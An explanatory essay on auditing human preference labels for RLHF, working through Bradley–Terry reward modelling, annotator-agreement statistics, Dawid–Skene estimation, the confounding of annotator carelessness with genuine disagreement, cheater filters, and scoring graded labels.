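# Checking the quality of human preference labels: why methods built for binary labels fall short, and what replaces them

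## Preference labels and the standard checks on binary labels

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model on people's judgements of which of two responses to a prompt is better. Each judgement is called a preference label, and the person who makes it is called an annotator. A developer who buys tens of thousands of these labels needs to know whether the annotators judged carefully and what to do when they disagree. Statisticians have worked on similar problems since the 1970s. Their standard methods suit questions with a short list of possible answers, one of them correct, such as whether a patient has a disease. Preference data is harder to check largely because there is often no correct answer to which response is better.

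### From a choice to a reward model

Each preference record contains a prompt, two responses and a person's choice between them. Lambert's *Lecture 8*, part of a course on RLHF, gives two reasons for collecting data in this form. People can recognize the better of two answers even when they couldn't write it themselves, and they can compare answers even when there is no right one. His example is two poems about an optimistic goldfish.

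The developer uses the choices to fit a reward model, a language model with an added output that assigns one number, the reward, to a response. The main model then learns to write responses that earn high rewards. The usual link between rewards and choices is a formula that Bradley and Terry published in 1952. If the first response has reward r₁ and the second r₂, then

P(first preferred) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(r₁ − r₂))).

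When two responses have equal rewards, the formula gives each a 0.5 probability of being chosen. A response that leads by one point has a probability of 0.73, and one that leads by two has a probability of 0.88. Fitting the model means finding the rewards that make the observed choices most probable. The loss for each pair is the negative logarithm of the probability that the formula gives to the annotator's choice. These probabilities depend only on the difference between the two rewards, so adding 10 to every reward changes nothing, and annotators never have to judge how good a response is in absolute terms.

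In its plain form, the loss also gives every label the same weight, so an expert who spent ten minutes on a pair has no more influence on the rewards than a person who clicked at random. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes preference data as judgements that people make under instructions and time pressure, on which two reasonable annotators may differ, and warns that an annotator may reward a wrong answer for its confidence. Developers still use human labels. The reward model behind *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025), for instance, learned from 82,000 pairs, a large part of them from two human-labelled collections, HelpSteer2 and HelpSteer3.

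### What annotators can answer

The simplest format has two options. Stanford Human Preferences contains 385,000 labels of this kind, none of them made by annotators. *When Weak LLMs Speak with Confidence, Preference Alignment Gets Stronger* (2026) reports that the dataset's creators inferred the labels from Reddit, counting one comment as preferred to another if it was posted later but still scored higher. Chatbot Arena, a public site where visitors compare the answers of two models, adds a third option for ties.

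Other projects collect graded labels, which also record how much better the chosen response is. In the MultiPref dataset, a preference can be clear or slight. Each of its 10,461 pairs has four labels, two from annotators with a graduate degree in the subject and two from ordinary crowdworkers. *ResponseRank* (2025) counted 26% of these labels as ties after removing overlong texts. For *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), 87 participants used a five-point scale from "A much better" to "B much better", with "about the same" in the middle. Anthropic's early work on Claude used an eight-point scale with no midpoint, so annotators had to favor one response.

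In *HelpSteer3-Preference*, Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) gave annotators six grades from −3 to 3, with no zero, plus an option for pairs in which neither response is valid. The published data still contains zeros because the team kept the three labels per pair that agreed best, averaged them and rounded. If two annotators find the second response slightly better (+1) and one finds the first slightly better (−1), the result is 0, whereas a majority vote would have recorded a win for the second response. A zero in HelpSteer3 therefore means that annotators were split, while a tie in MultiPref is one person's opinion that the responses are equally good.

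Rankings cover more than two responses. In *CHEEMS*, Wen, Lou and colleagues (2025) gathered five responses to each of about 2,500 Chinese prompts. They split each set into five tasks, each comparing three responses, and gave the tasks to different annotators. The annotators' preferences can contradict one another, for example when A beats B, B beats C and C beats A. To resolve this, the team drew the preferences as arrows between responses, searched for loops, merged the responses in each loop into a single rank and repeated the process until no loops remained.

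Much of this detail never reaches the reward model. According to Lambert, nearly everyone reduces the labels to "chosen" and "rejected" before fitting the Bradley–Terry formula. Liu, Pan and colleagues (2024) point out in *Reward Modeling with Ordinal Feedback* that the Llama 3 team asked annotators to rate the strength of each preference on four levels, then treated the top two levels as the same and discarded pairs rated at the other two. *Nemotron-Cascade* removed the pairs rated zero from HelpSteer3, which cut the dataset from 40,000 pairs to 36,000. After this reduction, the labels are binary, so the checks for binary labels seem to apply.

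### Majority vote, gold questions and agreement

Suppose each item has an unknown correct answer, +1 or −1, and several annotators label it. The simplest way to combine their labels is majority vote. It works well when most annotators are accurate and about equally so, and poorly when most are wrong or their accuracy varies widely, according to *A General Model for Aggregating Annotations Across Simple, Complex, and Multi-Object Annotation* (2023). If three annotators err independently and are right 90%, 80% and 70% of the time, their majority is right 90.2% of the time. Adding the two weaker annotators triples the cost and improves accuracy by only 0.2 percentage points over the best annotator alone.

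A project can estimate each annotator's accuracy by mixing in gold questions, which are items with an answer known in advance, and counting how many the annotator gets right. The estimate is direct but coarse. An annotator who gets 80 out of 100 right has a 95% interval of roughly 72% to 88%. Even that precision requires 100 items whose answers someone is already sure of.

Agreement between annotators needs no known answers. If two annotators agree on a share A of the items and would agree on a share C by luck, their chance-corrected agreement is

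(A − C) / (1 − C),

which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for what luck alone would produce. Cohen's kappa takes C from how often each of the two annotators uses each label, and Krippendorff's alpha takes it from the pooled labels of everyone.

Passonneau and Carpenter, in *The Benefits of a Model of Annotation*, list several ways in which such a figure misleads. Two annotators who make the same mistake agree, and two who always give the wrong answer reach a perfect 1. The mix of items matters too. Two annotators with 90% accuracy and independent errors agree on 82% of items. If both answers are equally common, C is 0.5 and kappa is 0.64. If one answer holds for 95% of the items, C climbs to 0.76 and kappa falls to 0.25, though neither annotator has got any worse. (Passonneau and Carpenter print −0.053 for this case because they enter the accuracy, 0.9, where the agreement rate belongs.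 The point survives the correction.)

Preference labels are usually balanced, since a project can shuffle which response comes first; the average label in HelpSteer3 is −0.003. Filtering is a bigger problem. Wang and colleagues report a kappa of 0.89, weighted to suit graded labels, but they computed it on the three labels per pair that agreed best, after removing pairs where even those three were more than two points apart. *HelpSteer2-Preference* (2024) reports that excluding pairs with an average label of 0 raised weighted kappa from 0.843 to 0.878. In *HelpSteer2* (2024), where annotators rated single responses, kappa for helpfulness was 0.465 before similar filtering and 0.706 after. Keeping the labels that agree best would raise agreement even among people who answer at random, so the higher kappa is weak evidence that the discarded labels were the bad ones.

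### Accuracy without known answers

With three annotators, agreement rates yield something better than a summary figure. The one-coin model describes each annotator by a single number, the accuracy a, which is the chance of giving the correct label on any item. Write a label as the correct answer times a factor, +1 when the annotator is right and −1 when wrong. On average the factor is a − (1 − a) = 2a − 1. Now multiply two annotators' labels for the same item. The correct answer appears twice and cancels, because +1 and −1 both have the square 1. Only the two factors remain, and if the errors are independent, their product averages

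(2a₁ − 1)(2a₂ − 1).

The agreement rate is one half plus half of this product.

If three annotators have accuracies of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7, their factors average 0.8, 0.6 and 0.4. The expected product is 0.48 for the first and second annotators, 0.32 for the first and third, and 0.24 for the second and third. These products correspond to agreement rates of 0.74, 0.66 and 0.62.

The calculation can also be reversed to recover the annotators' accuracies from the three agreement rates alone, without looking up any correct answers. Doubling each rate and subtracting 1 gives the products. Multiplying the two products that involve the first annotator and dividing by the one that does not gives the square of the first annotator's factor: 0.48 × 0.32 / 0.24 = 0.64. The square root is 0.8, so the accuracy is 0.9. For the second annotator, 0.48 × 0.24 / 0.32 = 0.36, which gives a factor of 0.6 and an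 accuracy of 0.8. For the third, 0.32 × 0.24 / 0.48 = 0.16, which gives a factor of 0.4 and an accuracy of 0.7.

The square root leaves the sign undetermined. Annotators with accuracies of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3 would agree at exactly the same rates, so we have to assume that these three do better than chance. Bonald and Combes (2016), in *A Minimax Optimal Algorithm for Crowdsourcing*, turn the formula into an estimator for larger groups and show that a weaker assumption is enough, namely that the factors of all annotators add up to more than zero. At least three annotators must also be informative, meaning that their accuracy differs from 0.5. Two are not enough, because factors with a product of 0.48 could come from accuracies of 0.9 and 0.8 or from 0.98 and 0.75.

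In practice, agreement rates are estimates, and the division magnifies their errors. On 100 shared items, a rate of 0.62 has a standard error of about 0.05. Observing 0.67 instead would lower the first annotator's estimated accuracy from 0.90 to 0.84, and observing 0.57 would raise it above 1. The magnification is much worse with weak annotators. In Bonald and Combes's proven guarantee, halving every annotator's factor multiplies the number of items needed for a given precision by about sixteen.

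The accuracies then determine how much each annotator's vote counts. When both answers are equally common, the best weight for an annotator with accuracy a is log(a / (1 − a)), which gives 2.20, 1.39 and 0.85 for the three annotators. The two weaker annotators together slightly outweigh the strongest, so the weighted vote always matches the majority vote in this example. If the third annotator's accuracy were 0.65, the first would outweigh the other two combined.

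### The Dawid–Skene model

A single accuracy figure cannot describe a doctor who rarely misses a disease but often diagnoses one in healthy people. In *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, Dawid and Skene (1979) studied errors in patient records and gave each annotator a table of error rates instead. This table, called a confusion matrix, holds the probability of each label the annotator might give for every possible correct answer. Neither the tables nor the correct answers are known, but either would be easy to work out from the other. The method therefore starts from a rough guess at the answers, such as the majority vote, and alternates between estimating the tables from the answers and the answers from the tables.

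1. Take the current tables as right and compute, for every item, the probability of each possible correct answer. This is the share of items with that answer, times the probability of each label that the item received, scaled so that the probabilities for the item add up to 1.
2. Take those probabilities as right and count again. An annotator's rate of calling healthy patients ill is the number of healthy patients this annotator called ill, divided by the number of healthy patients this annotator saw, where a patient who is healthy with probability 0.7 counts as 0.7 of a healthy patient. The shares of the answers get the same treatment.

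The two steps repeat until the estimates stop changing. Dawid and Skene called the procedure "slow but sure". Ibrahim, Traganitis and colleagues (2024) warn in *Learning From Crowdsourced Noisy Labels* that it can stop at a local optimum instead of the best overall answer, so the starting guess matters.

Passonneau and Carpenter work through the first step for one item that two annotators labeled category 1 and a third labeled category 2. These three labels have probabilities 0.75, 0.65 and 0.1 if category 1 is correct, and 0.4, 0.3 and 0.8 if category 2 is correct. Category 2 covers 80% of all items. Multiplying each category's share by its label probabilities gives 0.2 × 0.75 × 0.65 × 0.1 = 0.00975 for category 1 and 0.8 × 0.4 × 0.3 × 0.8 = 0.0768 for category 2. Category 2 therefore has a probability of 0.89, even though most annotators chose category 1. Much of that comes from its 80%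 share. With equal shares, as in preference data with shuffled order, category 2 would still be more likely, but its probability would be 0.66. An annotator whose labels are unrelated to the correct answer doesn't change the result here, because the same factor multiplies both products and cancels.

### Six assumptions

These inferences from agreement to accuracy depend on assumptions, most of which appear in the tutorial by Ibrahim and colleagues. A choice between two responses is a binary label, but it can violate all of these assumptions.

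1. Each item has one correct label. For two poems there may be none. In the usual reading of preference data, as Liu and colleagues describe it, the annotator is a random draw from a population, and the label falls on the first response with the probability that a member of that population prefers it. If careful people split 60 to 40 on every pair, the one-coin model gives each of them an accuracy of 0.6, however hard they worked.

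2. Given the correct label, annotators err independently. Suppose two annotators with an accuracy of 0.7 copy from each other, and a third with 0.8 works alone. The copiers agree on everything, and the three-annotator formula assigns them an accuracy of 1.0 and the honest third one 0.62. Copying is the extreme case. A shared weakness for long or confident answers works in the same direction.

3. Error rates depend on the annotator and not on the item. Imagine that half the pairs are so easy that everyone gets them right and half so close that everyone guesses. True accuracy is 0.75, but the annotators agree on 75% of pairs, and from that the formula computes 0.85. Preference pairs do vary like this. When ten participants in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* judged the same pairs again after three days, they chose the same side in 74% of the cases they had first called "much better" and in 59%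 of those they had called "slightly better".

4. Items have nothing to do with one another. Five responses to a prompt make ten pairs, and each response takes part in four of them. An annotator who falls for one fluent, false answer will get several of its pairs wrong together, so ten labels carry less evidence than ten separate items would. The links also hold information, because A over B and B over C say something about A and C. The Bradley–Terry model uses this, and some versions of it estimate each annotator's reliability along with the scores.

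5. The options mean the same to everyone. "Better" may mean more accurate to one annotator and shorter or kinder to another. On graded scales the words of degree vary as well. Wang and colleagues found labels bunched around −2 and 2 in the parts of HelpSteer3 that one vendor handled and around 0 in the part that another did, and they could not tell whether the vendors' training or easier prompts were the cause. "First" and "second" are also not categories in the way that "ill" and "healthy" are, since swapping the responses flips the correct label. A Dawid–Skene table built on them can show that an annotator favours the left-hand side of the screen. It cannot show what kind of response the annotator misjudges.

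6. Several annotators label each item, and the same annotators meet often enough to compare. With one label per item the Dawid–Skene method simply returns that label, as *End-to-End Annotator Bias Approximation on Crowdsourced Single-Label Sentiment Analysis* (2021) notes. Overlap can be thin even in generous datasets. More than 6,400 people worked on HelpSteer3, which comes to some 20 to 30 labels each on the pairs that survived filtering, while a table for six options has 30 error rates to estimate. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* the second annotator is missing by design: participants compared answers to their own queries, one of which drew on their own stored memories, and nobody else could say which they would rather have received.

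## What counts as an error when annotators may rightly differ

Before anyone can count the errors in preference labels, they need a definition of an error that doesn't rest on a correct answer.

Two annotators can choose differently for at least four reasons. One may have been careless and clicked without reading. The responses may be so evenly matched that the same attentive person could pick either one on another day. The annotators may have different tastes, where one wants a short answer and the other a thorough one, and each would make the same choice every time. Or they may have no real opinion. A person asked which of two greetings is better can read both attentively, find nothing to prefer, and pick one because the form requires a choice.

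Only carelessness is a failure of the annotator. When two responses are close in quality, an honest label can be noisy, and when tastes differ, each label is right for the person who gave it. If people answer without having an opinion, the problem is the question. A workable definition of an error is therefore a label that the annotator chose without judging the responses. Under this definition, a label that disagrees with nine others can be sound, and a label chosen by coin flip is an error even if it matches the majority. Unfortunately, the label alone doesn't show how the annotator chose it.

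### Carelessness and close calls look the same

Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *How Humans Help LLMs*, describe each annotator by a diligence η, the share of pairs that the annotator judges with care. On those pairs, the annotator behaves like a random draw from a population of careful people and picks the first response with probability p, the preference probability. On all other pairs the annotator flips a coin. The chance of choosing the first response is therefore

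ηp + (1 − η)/2 = (1 + ηm)/2,

where m = 2p − 1 is the margin, which is 0 for an evenly split pair and +1 or −1 for a unanimous one.

This formula depends on diligence (η) and margin (m) only through their product. If we multiply every annotator's η by a constant and divide every pair's m by the same constant, every possible table of labels has the same probability as before, provided that no η exceeds 1 and every m stays between −1 and 1. Collecting more labels or hiring more annotators therefore doesn't help us distinguish the original values from the rescaled ones.

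If a choice of the first response counts as +1 and a choice of the second as −1, an annotator's choice on a given pair averages ηm, the product of two annotators' choices averages η₁η₂m², and the two agree with probability (1 + η₁η₂m²)/2. If everyone is fully careful and careful people split 70 to 30 on every pair, the margin is 0.4 in size and two annotators agree (1 + 0.16)/2 = 58% of the time. The agreement rate is also 58% if careful people would be unanimous on every pair but each annotator is careful on only 40% of them. The one-coin model gives everyone an accuracy of 0.7 in both cases. Yet in the first case every label reflects a careful judgment, and replacing the annotators would gain nothing. In the second, 60% of the labels are coin flips, and fully careful annotators would agree every time.

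Any agreement rate allows these two extreme readings, and real data will lie somewhere between them.

| Two annotators agree on | If everyone is careful, people split | If every pair is clear, annotators are careful on |
|---|---|---|
| 52% of pairs | 60 to 40 | 20% of pairs |
| 58% | 70 to 30 | 40% |
| 68% | 80 to 20 | 60% |
| 82% | 90 to 10 | 80% |

Published noise figures need the same caution. Liu and colleagues cite four papers from 2023 for the claim that preference noise exceeds 20% in many datasets. If noise means disagreement with the majority view, even fully careful annotators have a noise rate of 20% on pairs that split people 80 to 20, and two of them agree on only 68% of such pairs. The share of pairs that split people almost evenly also varies greatly between datasets. When Liu and colleagues estimated preference probabilities with reward models, most pairs in the PKU dataset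 were near one half, while most in the Skywork dataset had a clear preference. On pairs near one half, careful and careless annotators give statistically similar labels, so an inspector could hardly tell them apart even if he knew every preference probability exactly.

Repeated judgments by the same person can provide a little more evidence. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, participants who judged pairs a second time switched sides more often where they had first called the difference slight. If they judged these pairs as carefully as the others, the extra switching must come from the pairs being close.

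The limits on η and m also help somewhat. If 90% of a large group choose the same response, the group's average diligence times the margin is 0.8, and since no margin exceeds 1, the average diligence must be at least 0.8. The group must be large because a small one can easily agree by chance. Four people flipping coins would be unanimous on one pair in eight.

### What survives is a ranking

The unknown constant multiplies everyone's diligence equally, so it cancels when we divide one annotator's diligence by another's. For example, if three annotators with diligences of 0.8, 0.6 and 0.4 label pairs whose squared margins average 0.5, the first and third agree on 58% of pairs and the second and third on 56%. Doubling these rates and subtracting 1 gives 0.16 and 0.12. Their ratio, 4 to 3, is the ratio of the first annotator's diligence to the second's. We can therefore learn that one annotator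 is a third more diligent than another without learning how diligent either one is.

The ranking is fragile in practice. All three annotators must label about 3,800 pairs in common before a gap of two percentage points between the agreement rates is twice its standard error. The comparison also goes wrong if one annotator receives easier pairs than another. It also assumes that all annotators' careful judgements come from the same population, so someone with unusual tastes, who agrees less with others, ranks lower however carefully they work.

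Finding the constant itself requires information beyond the ordinary labels, such as pairs with a known margin or pairs shown twice to the same person.

### How a binary model reverses a minority's votes

Unusual taste can have worse consequences for an annotator than a low rank. Suppose 80% of annotators prefer short answers, 20% prefer thorough ones, and every pair has one short and one thorough answer. Nobody is careless, and everyone follows their own taste 90% of the time. Two annotators then agree on 82% of pairs if they have the same taste and on 18% if they have opposite tastes.

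The one-coin model fits these agreement rates perfectly with an accuracy of 0.9 for the majority and 0.1 for the minority, and equally well with the two figures swapped. To choose between these solutions, Bonald and Combes assume that twice the accuracy minus one, summed over all annotators, is greater than zero. When the two camps are equally consistent, this assumption means that the larger camp is counted as correct.

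The model goes wrong when it combines the votes. An accuracy of 0.9 gives a weight of 2.20, as before, but an accuracy of 0.1 gives −2.20. Because that weight is negative, a minority annotator's vote for the thorough answer counts as evidence for the short one. If four majority annotators vote for the short answer and one minority annotator votes against it, the weighted votes add up to 11, and the model computes a probability of 0.99998 that the short answer is correct, although only 74% of choices in the population go to that answer. If the minority annotator also voted for the short answer, the computed probability would fall to 0.9986, even though the vote would then be unanimous.

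Reversing an annotator's labels would be right if the annotator had confused the two buttons. But the model cannot distinguish that annotator from one with the opposite taste, since both produce the same labels.

In most projects, annotators' tastes will conflict on some pairs and agree on others. If the two camps oppose each other on 30% of pairs, the minority's estimated accuracy is 0.66 and its votes get less than a third of the weight of the majority's. The lower weight also applies to the other 70% of pairs, where the minority judges just as the majority does. Once the camps oppose each other on more than half the pairs, the minority's estimated accuracy falls below one half and the method starts to reverse its votes.

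Measuring how much disagreement comes from taste is difficult. In *PluriHarms*, Li, Mire and colleagues (2026) had the same 100 annotators rate the harmfulness of 150 prompts from 0 to 100, and recorded the annotators' demographic and psychological traits. Annotators with more experience of online toxicity gave higher ratings, and male, liberal or more educated annotators gave lower ones. These traits explained 2.3% of the variance in the ratings, or 6.9% when the model included combinations of traits, while features of the prompts explained 27%. Li and colleagues point out that most of the variation lies between prompts, which limits what any trait could explain. The unexplained variance would still include any taste that the measured traits miss, mixed with noise. Because the annotators rated single prompts, the study also gives no direct estimate for preferences between responses.

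### Answers without an opinion

Survey researchers have long known that people will answer questions even when they have no view. In 1964 the political scientist Philip Converse found that many people gave practically unrelated answers when asked the same political question months apart. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that preference labels have the same problem, and that developers should check whether a label expresses a preference before deciding how to combine it with other labels.

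They distinguish answers without any opinion from preferences that people construct on the spot, depending on which feature of a response catches their attention. To detect both, they propose four checks of consistency:

- Show the same item again later. Ratings that jump about suggest that there was no opinion to begin with.
- Ask the same question in different words. Large differences suggest a preference constructed from the wording.
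- Swap the order of the two responses. A changed verdict suggests that the annotator took a shortcut.
- Compare answers to several items that involve the same value. Low correlation suggests that the annotator has no coherent position.

An annotator who always clicks on the left fails the repeated-item check only if the responses swap places. One who always picks the longer response could pass either way. Ghafouri and colleagues acknowledge that a person who consistently takes "helpful" to mean "informative" will also look reliable, even if the project meant something else.

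Their evidence comes from PRISM, an existing collection of conversations in which people scored language models' replies from 1 to 100. They found 44 cases where a person scored the same reply by the same model to the same prompt at least 15 points apart. They attributed 25 of these to a lack of opinion and 14 to constructed preferences. One annotator gave the reply "Hi there! How can I help you today?" scores of 10, 50 and 100. Another gave scores of 87 and 54 to a neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model, which a person might find balanced at one moment and evasive at another.

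The examples are persuasive, but the counts are weaker evidence than they look. The coders judged from the content of each exchange whether anyone could plausibly have an opinion about it, which nearly guaranteed their finding that every inconsistency on generic content reflected a missing opinion. They required the prompt, reply and model to match, but not the earlier conversation, and a reply to "thank you" may deserve a different score after good advice than after bad. They examined only inconsistent cases, so the 57% without an opinion is not a share of all labels. The paper also reports PRISM's overall inconsistency rate as 19.9% in the main text but about 55% in an appendix.

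To test the effect of wording, Ghafouri and colleagues used PluriHarms ratings for three pairs of prompts that they judged equivalent. They found that 16.7% of annotators' rating pairs differed by more than 30 points. The figure was 24.2% for two prompts about disabling a nuclear reactor's safety systems, but the average ratings of those prompts also differed by 15 points, so annotators may have seen a real difference between "ignoring alarms" and "suppressing automatic shutdown mechanisms". For two prompts about finding weaknesses in software, 22.2% of annotators gave ratings more than 30 points apart, but the averages differed by only about one point. The individual differences went in both directions and cancelled out, as one would expect if people were unsure.

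### Does removing inconsistent annotators change the result?

The paper's best-known figure is 18.6%, the reported share of prompts for which filtering out inconsistent annotators flips the majority's verdict on whether the prompt is harmful. According to an appendix, however, the verdict flips for 17 of the 150 prompts (11.3%) when only the consistent annotators remain, and for 11 when only the inconsistent ones do. The 18.6% seems to come from adding the two counts, which gives 18.7%, but a project that filters out inconsistent annotators would see only the first kind of flip.

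Even 11.3% is a lot, partly because of the choice of prompts. Li and colleagues wanted to study disagreement, so they aimed for 64% of their prompts to fall in the middle three of eleven harm levels. A modest shift in ratings will move many of these borderline prompts across the threshold. The same filter would move fewer in a dataset of mostly clear cases.

It is also doubtful that the filter removes the right people. Ghafouri and colleagues calculated how much each annotator's ratings varied among prompts on the same theme, such as self-harm, and compared this with a random baseline for that annotator. But prompts on one theme can differ widely in severity, so the ratings of someone who carefully separates mild requests from dangerous ones will vary more than those of someone who rates the whole theme around 90. The more consistent half of the annotators gave ratings 13.2 points higher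 on average. Ghafouri and colleagues take this to mean that unstable annotators are more permissive, but the difference could also arise because ratings close to 100 have little room to vary.

Demographic and psychological traits barely predicted which annotators were inconsistent, so a project could not screen for inconsistency by choosing whom to hire. Ghafouri and colleagues acknowledge that it is still an open question whether the filter improves a reward model.

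### Filters for cheaters remove dissenters

In *Balancing Quality and Variation*, Fleisig, Orlikowski and colleagues (2025) tested filters on two datasets in which the cheaters, annotators who submit labels without judging the items, had already been identified. Every annotator answered every question. In DICES-350, 123 people rated 350 items for harmful language on a three-point scale, and 19 were cheaters. In a survey on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks, 207 people answered 16 questions about their experience of such work on a seven-point scale, and 40 were cheaters.

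The study compared three ways of scoring annotators, with random scores as a baseline. MACE is a statistical model that assumes an annotator either gives the correct answer or follows a personal habit, and it scores annotators by their estimated probability of giving the correct answer. CrowdTruth scores annotators by their agreement with others, and penalizes disagreement less on items that annotators generally disagree about. The third method averages each annotator's Cohen's kappa with all the others. For each method, Fleisig and colleagues removed the lowest-scoring annotators a few at a time and checked whom they had removed.

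Removing nobody is a hard baseline to beat because it classifies every honest annotator correctly, and honest annotators make up 85% of the people in DICES-350 and 81% in the survey. No method beat this baseline on the survey. On DICES-350, MACE and kappa beat it as long as they removed fewer than 10% of annotators, and did best at 2% to 4%. CrowdTruth soon fell below it. When more than about 5% of annotators were removed, every method moved the average labels away from those of the honest annotators, and removals generally reduced the variety of answers within each item. Since 5% of the DICES-350 annotators is six people, a project that stopped there would leave at least 13 of the 19 cheaters.

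The methods failed because real cheaters did not behave as expected. Most were statistically indistinguishable from honest annotators, and those who stood out gave unusually uniform answers. Fleisig and colleagues confirmed the problem by testing the methods on artificial cheaters. All three methods caught those that answered at random, but only MACE caught those that always gave the dataset's most common answer, and only in DICES-350. On subjective questions, someone who always gives the most common answer may agree with other annotators more often than an honest dissenter does.

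Neither dataset contains preferences between responses. The team considered two that do, MultiPref and HelpSteer2, but nobody had identified the cheaters in them. The result should partly carry over to preference labels. If a project shuffles the order of responses, an annotator who always clicks on the left will agree with others only at chance level, so an agreement score would expose them. Always choosing the longer response is a closer parallel. Where most people lean towards longer answers, an annotator who only compares lengths will score well, and a careful one who prefers shorter answers will look like a cheater.

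### Is the majority label good enough?

Random carelessness may not matter much for training, because the majority label will usually still be right. As long as annotators have some diligence, (1 + ηm)/2 is above one half whenever m is above zero, so random guesses make the more popular response harder to identify but don't change which response leads in a large enough group. If people split 70 to 30, a vote among five fully careful annotators picks the more popular response 84% of the time. If the five are careful on only half the pairs, the figure is 68%, and the developer can raise it by buying more labels.

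But a reward model also learns how widely one response is preferred. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, a 70 to 30 split corresponds to a reward difference of 0.85. Training on the individual labels of careful annotators recovers this difference. Training on five-person majority labels makes the split look like 84 to 16 and nearly doubles the difference, to 1.64. By contrast, individual labels from annotators who are careful only half the time make the split look like 60 to 40 and shrink the difference to 0.41.

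Voting magnifies shared biases in the same way. If 60% of individual choices favour the longer of two equally good answers, so will 68% of majority labels from groups of five and 85% of those from groups of 25. In *Crowdsourcing subjective annotations using pairwise comparisons reduces bias and error*, Narimanzadeh, Badie-Modiri and colleagues (2023) simulated subjective labelling, such as judging whether comments are toxic. Majority votes on single items tended to magnify a group's bias, and comparisons between items were less prone to this. They recommend such comparisons, which preference projects already use, but their simulations don't test what happens when a project takes a majority vote over the comparisons. They also treat the population's average view as the truth, which makes little sense when people are split into two opposing camps.

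With the 80/20 split of taste, a majority vote among many annotators labels the short answer as better on every pair, discarding the 26% of choices that went to the thorough answer. A single reward model trained on the individual labels would still favour short answers, but by a finite reward difference of about 1.05. Serving both groups requires models with separate rewards.

So the reply holds up where nearly all careful people would choose the same response, and it is weakest on contested questions. Ghafouri and colleagues concede that models trained with RLHF work well in practice. They suggest that the flaws in the labels may be harmless in ordinary use, or that evaluations share the flaws of the training data and so fail to show them. Projects don't have to settle this when collecting the data if they keep the individual labels. Anyone can compute a majority from those later, but nobody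 can tell from a stored majority label whether the vote was five to none or three to two. Projects often fail to keep the individual labels. Fleisig and colleagues considered 22 datasets for their study and could use only two. They ruled out several of the others because the answers of the excluded annotators were no longer available.

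## Scoring and modelling graded labels

A project that keeps its individual labels can also keep their grades. Suppose annotators use a five-point scale, where 0 means that response A is clearly better, 1 that A is slightly better, 2 a tie, 3 that B is slightly better and 4 that B is clearly better. Each label has a direction and a strength, but tools built for binary labels can't represent the strength.

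### What binary tools do with five grades

Counting only exact matches treats grades of 4 and 3 as just as much of a disagreement as grades of 4 and 0. Two careful annotators who both prefer B will often differ over whether it is "slightly" or "clearly" better, so their exact agreement can be low even if they always pick the same winner.

Reducing every label to its direction avoids this, but it discards the strength ratings the project paid to collect, and the project still has to decide how to handle ties. Dropping ties would remove about a quarter of MultiPref's labels. It would also exclude from the audit anyone who always answers 2 (a tie), since they would have no labels left to check. Counting a tie as half a vote for each side keeps that person in the audit, but gives them the same 50% score as someone who guesses.

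The Dawid–Skene model can treat the grades as five unrelated categories. An annotator's table then has five rows, one for each correct grade, and each row has four free numbers because its probabilities add up to 1. That makes 20 numbers per annotator, compared with 2 for a binary label. Left/right symmetry halves this to 10. Swapping the responses turns a 0 into a 4 and a 1 into a 3, so the bottom two rows mirror the top two, and the row for ties mirrors itself, which leaves it two free numbers. Even so, an annotator with 30 labels provides only three per number. The model also ignores the order of the grades, so shuffling their names would not change its results.

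### Three annotators under different scores

Suppose we have trusted reference labels for five pairs: 0, 1, 3, 4 and 4. Annotator C avoids the extremes and answers 1, 1, 3, 3, 3. Annotator D answers 0, 1, 3, 4, 0, matching the reference on every pair but the last, where D strongly disagrees. Annotator T cheats by always answering 2. Five pairs are far too few to judge anyone, but they are enough to show how much our assessment of annotators depends on the score we choose.

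| Score | C | D | T |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact matches | 2 of 5 | 4 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| Same direction | 5 of 5 | 4 of 5 | only ties |
| Mean absolute distance | 0.6 | 0.8 | 1.6 |
| Mean squared distance | 0.6 | 3.2 | 2.8 |
| Kappa, unweighted | 0.25 | 0.74 | 0 |
| Kappa, linear weights | 0.62 | 0.58 | 0 |
| Kappa, quadratic weights | 0.84 | 0.46 | 0 |
| Krippendorff's alpha, squared distance | 0.85 | 0.49 | 0.07 |

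Exact matching gives credit only for choosing the same grade as the reference, so C loses marks for a harmless habit in using the scale. The direction score gives credit for picking the same winner and puts C first. Distance scores give more credit the closer a grade is to the reference, and squaring the distance makes one large miss count heavily. D's single disagreement is four grades off and adds 4² = 16 to the total. T, the cheater, is never more than two grades off and totals only 14 across all five pairs, so T beats D on mean squared distance.

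The same thing can happen when careful people disagree. If their labels on a pair have mean μ and variance v, the expected squared distance between two of them is 2v, and the expected squared distance between T's label and one of theirs is v + (2 − μ)². T therefore does better than a careful annotator when v is larger than (2 − μ)². On a pair that half of careful people grade 0 and half grade 4, the careful annotator's expected squared distance is 8 and T's is 4. On a pair that half grade 3 and half grade 4, the figures are 0.5 and 2.5, so T does worse. Absolute distance penalises D less, but T still does at least as well as a careful annotator on any pair where the median label is 2.

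### Weighted kappa and alpha

Weighted kappa corrects for this by asking how large the distance would be if the annotator's labels had nothing to do with the pairs. It is

1 − (observed mean distance) / (mean distance after shuffling),

where shuffling means matching every label of the annotator with every reference label. With quadratic weights, the distance is squared. C's observed distance is 0.6 and the shuffled one is 3.64, so kappa is 1 − 0.6/3.64 = 0.84. For D it is 1 − 3.2/5.92 = 0.46. Shuffling five identical labels changes nothing, so T's two distances are both 2.8 and kappa is exactly 0. Anyone who gives the same answer to every question gets 0, however central that answer is.

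The weights are harder to choose. D scores much higher than C with unweighted kappa, the two score nearly the same with linear weights, and C scores much higher with quadratic weights. None of these options suits preference labels perfectly, because the distance from 1 to 3 equals the distance from 2 to 4, yet only 1 and 3 indicate different winners.

Because left and right are arbitrary, it also makes sense to count every pair in both orders. Quadratic kappa then has a simple form. If we subtract 2 from every label and call the results x for the annotator and y for the reference, it is

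2Σxy / (Σx² + Σy²).

This gives 16/19 = 0.84 for C and 12/28 = 0.43 for D. A strong label on the correct side adds at most 4 to Σxy, a slight one adds 1 or 2, and a tie adds nothing.

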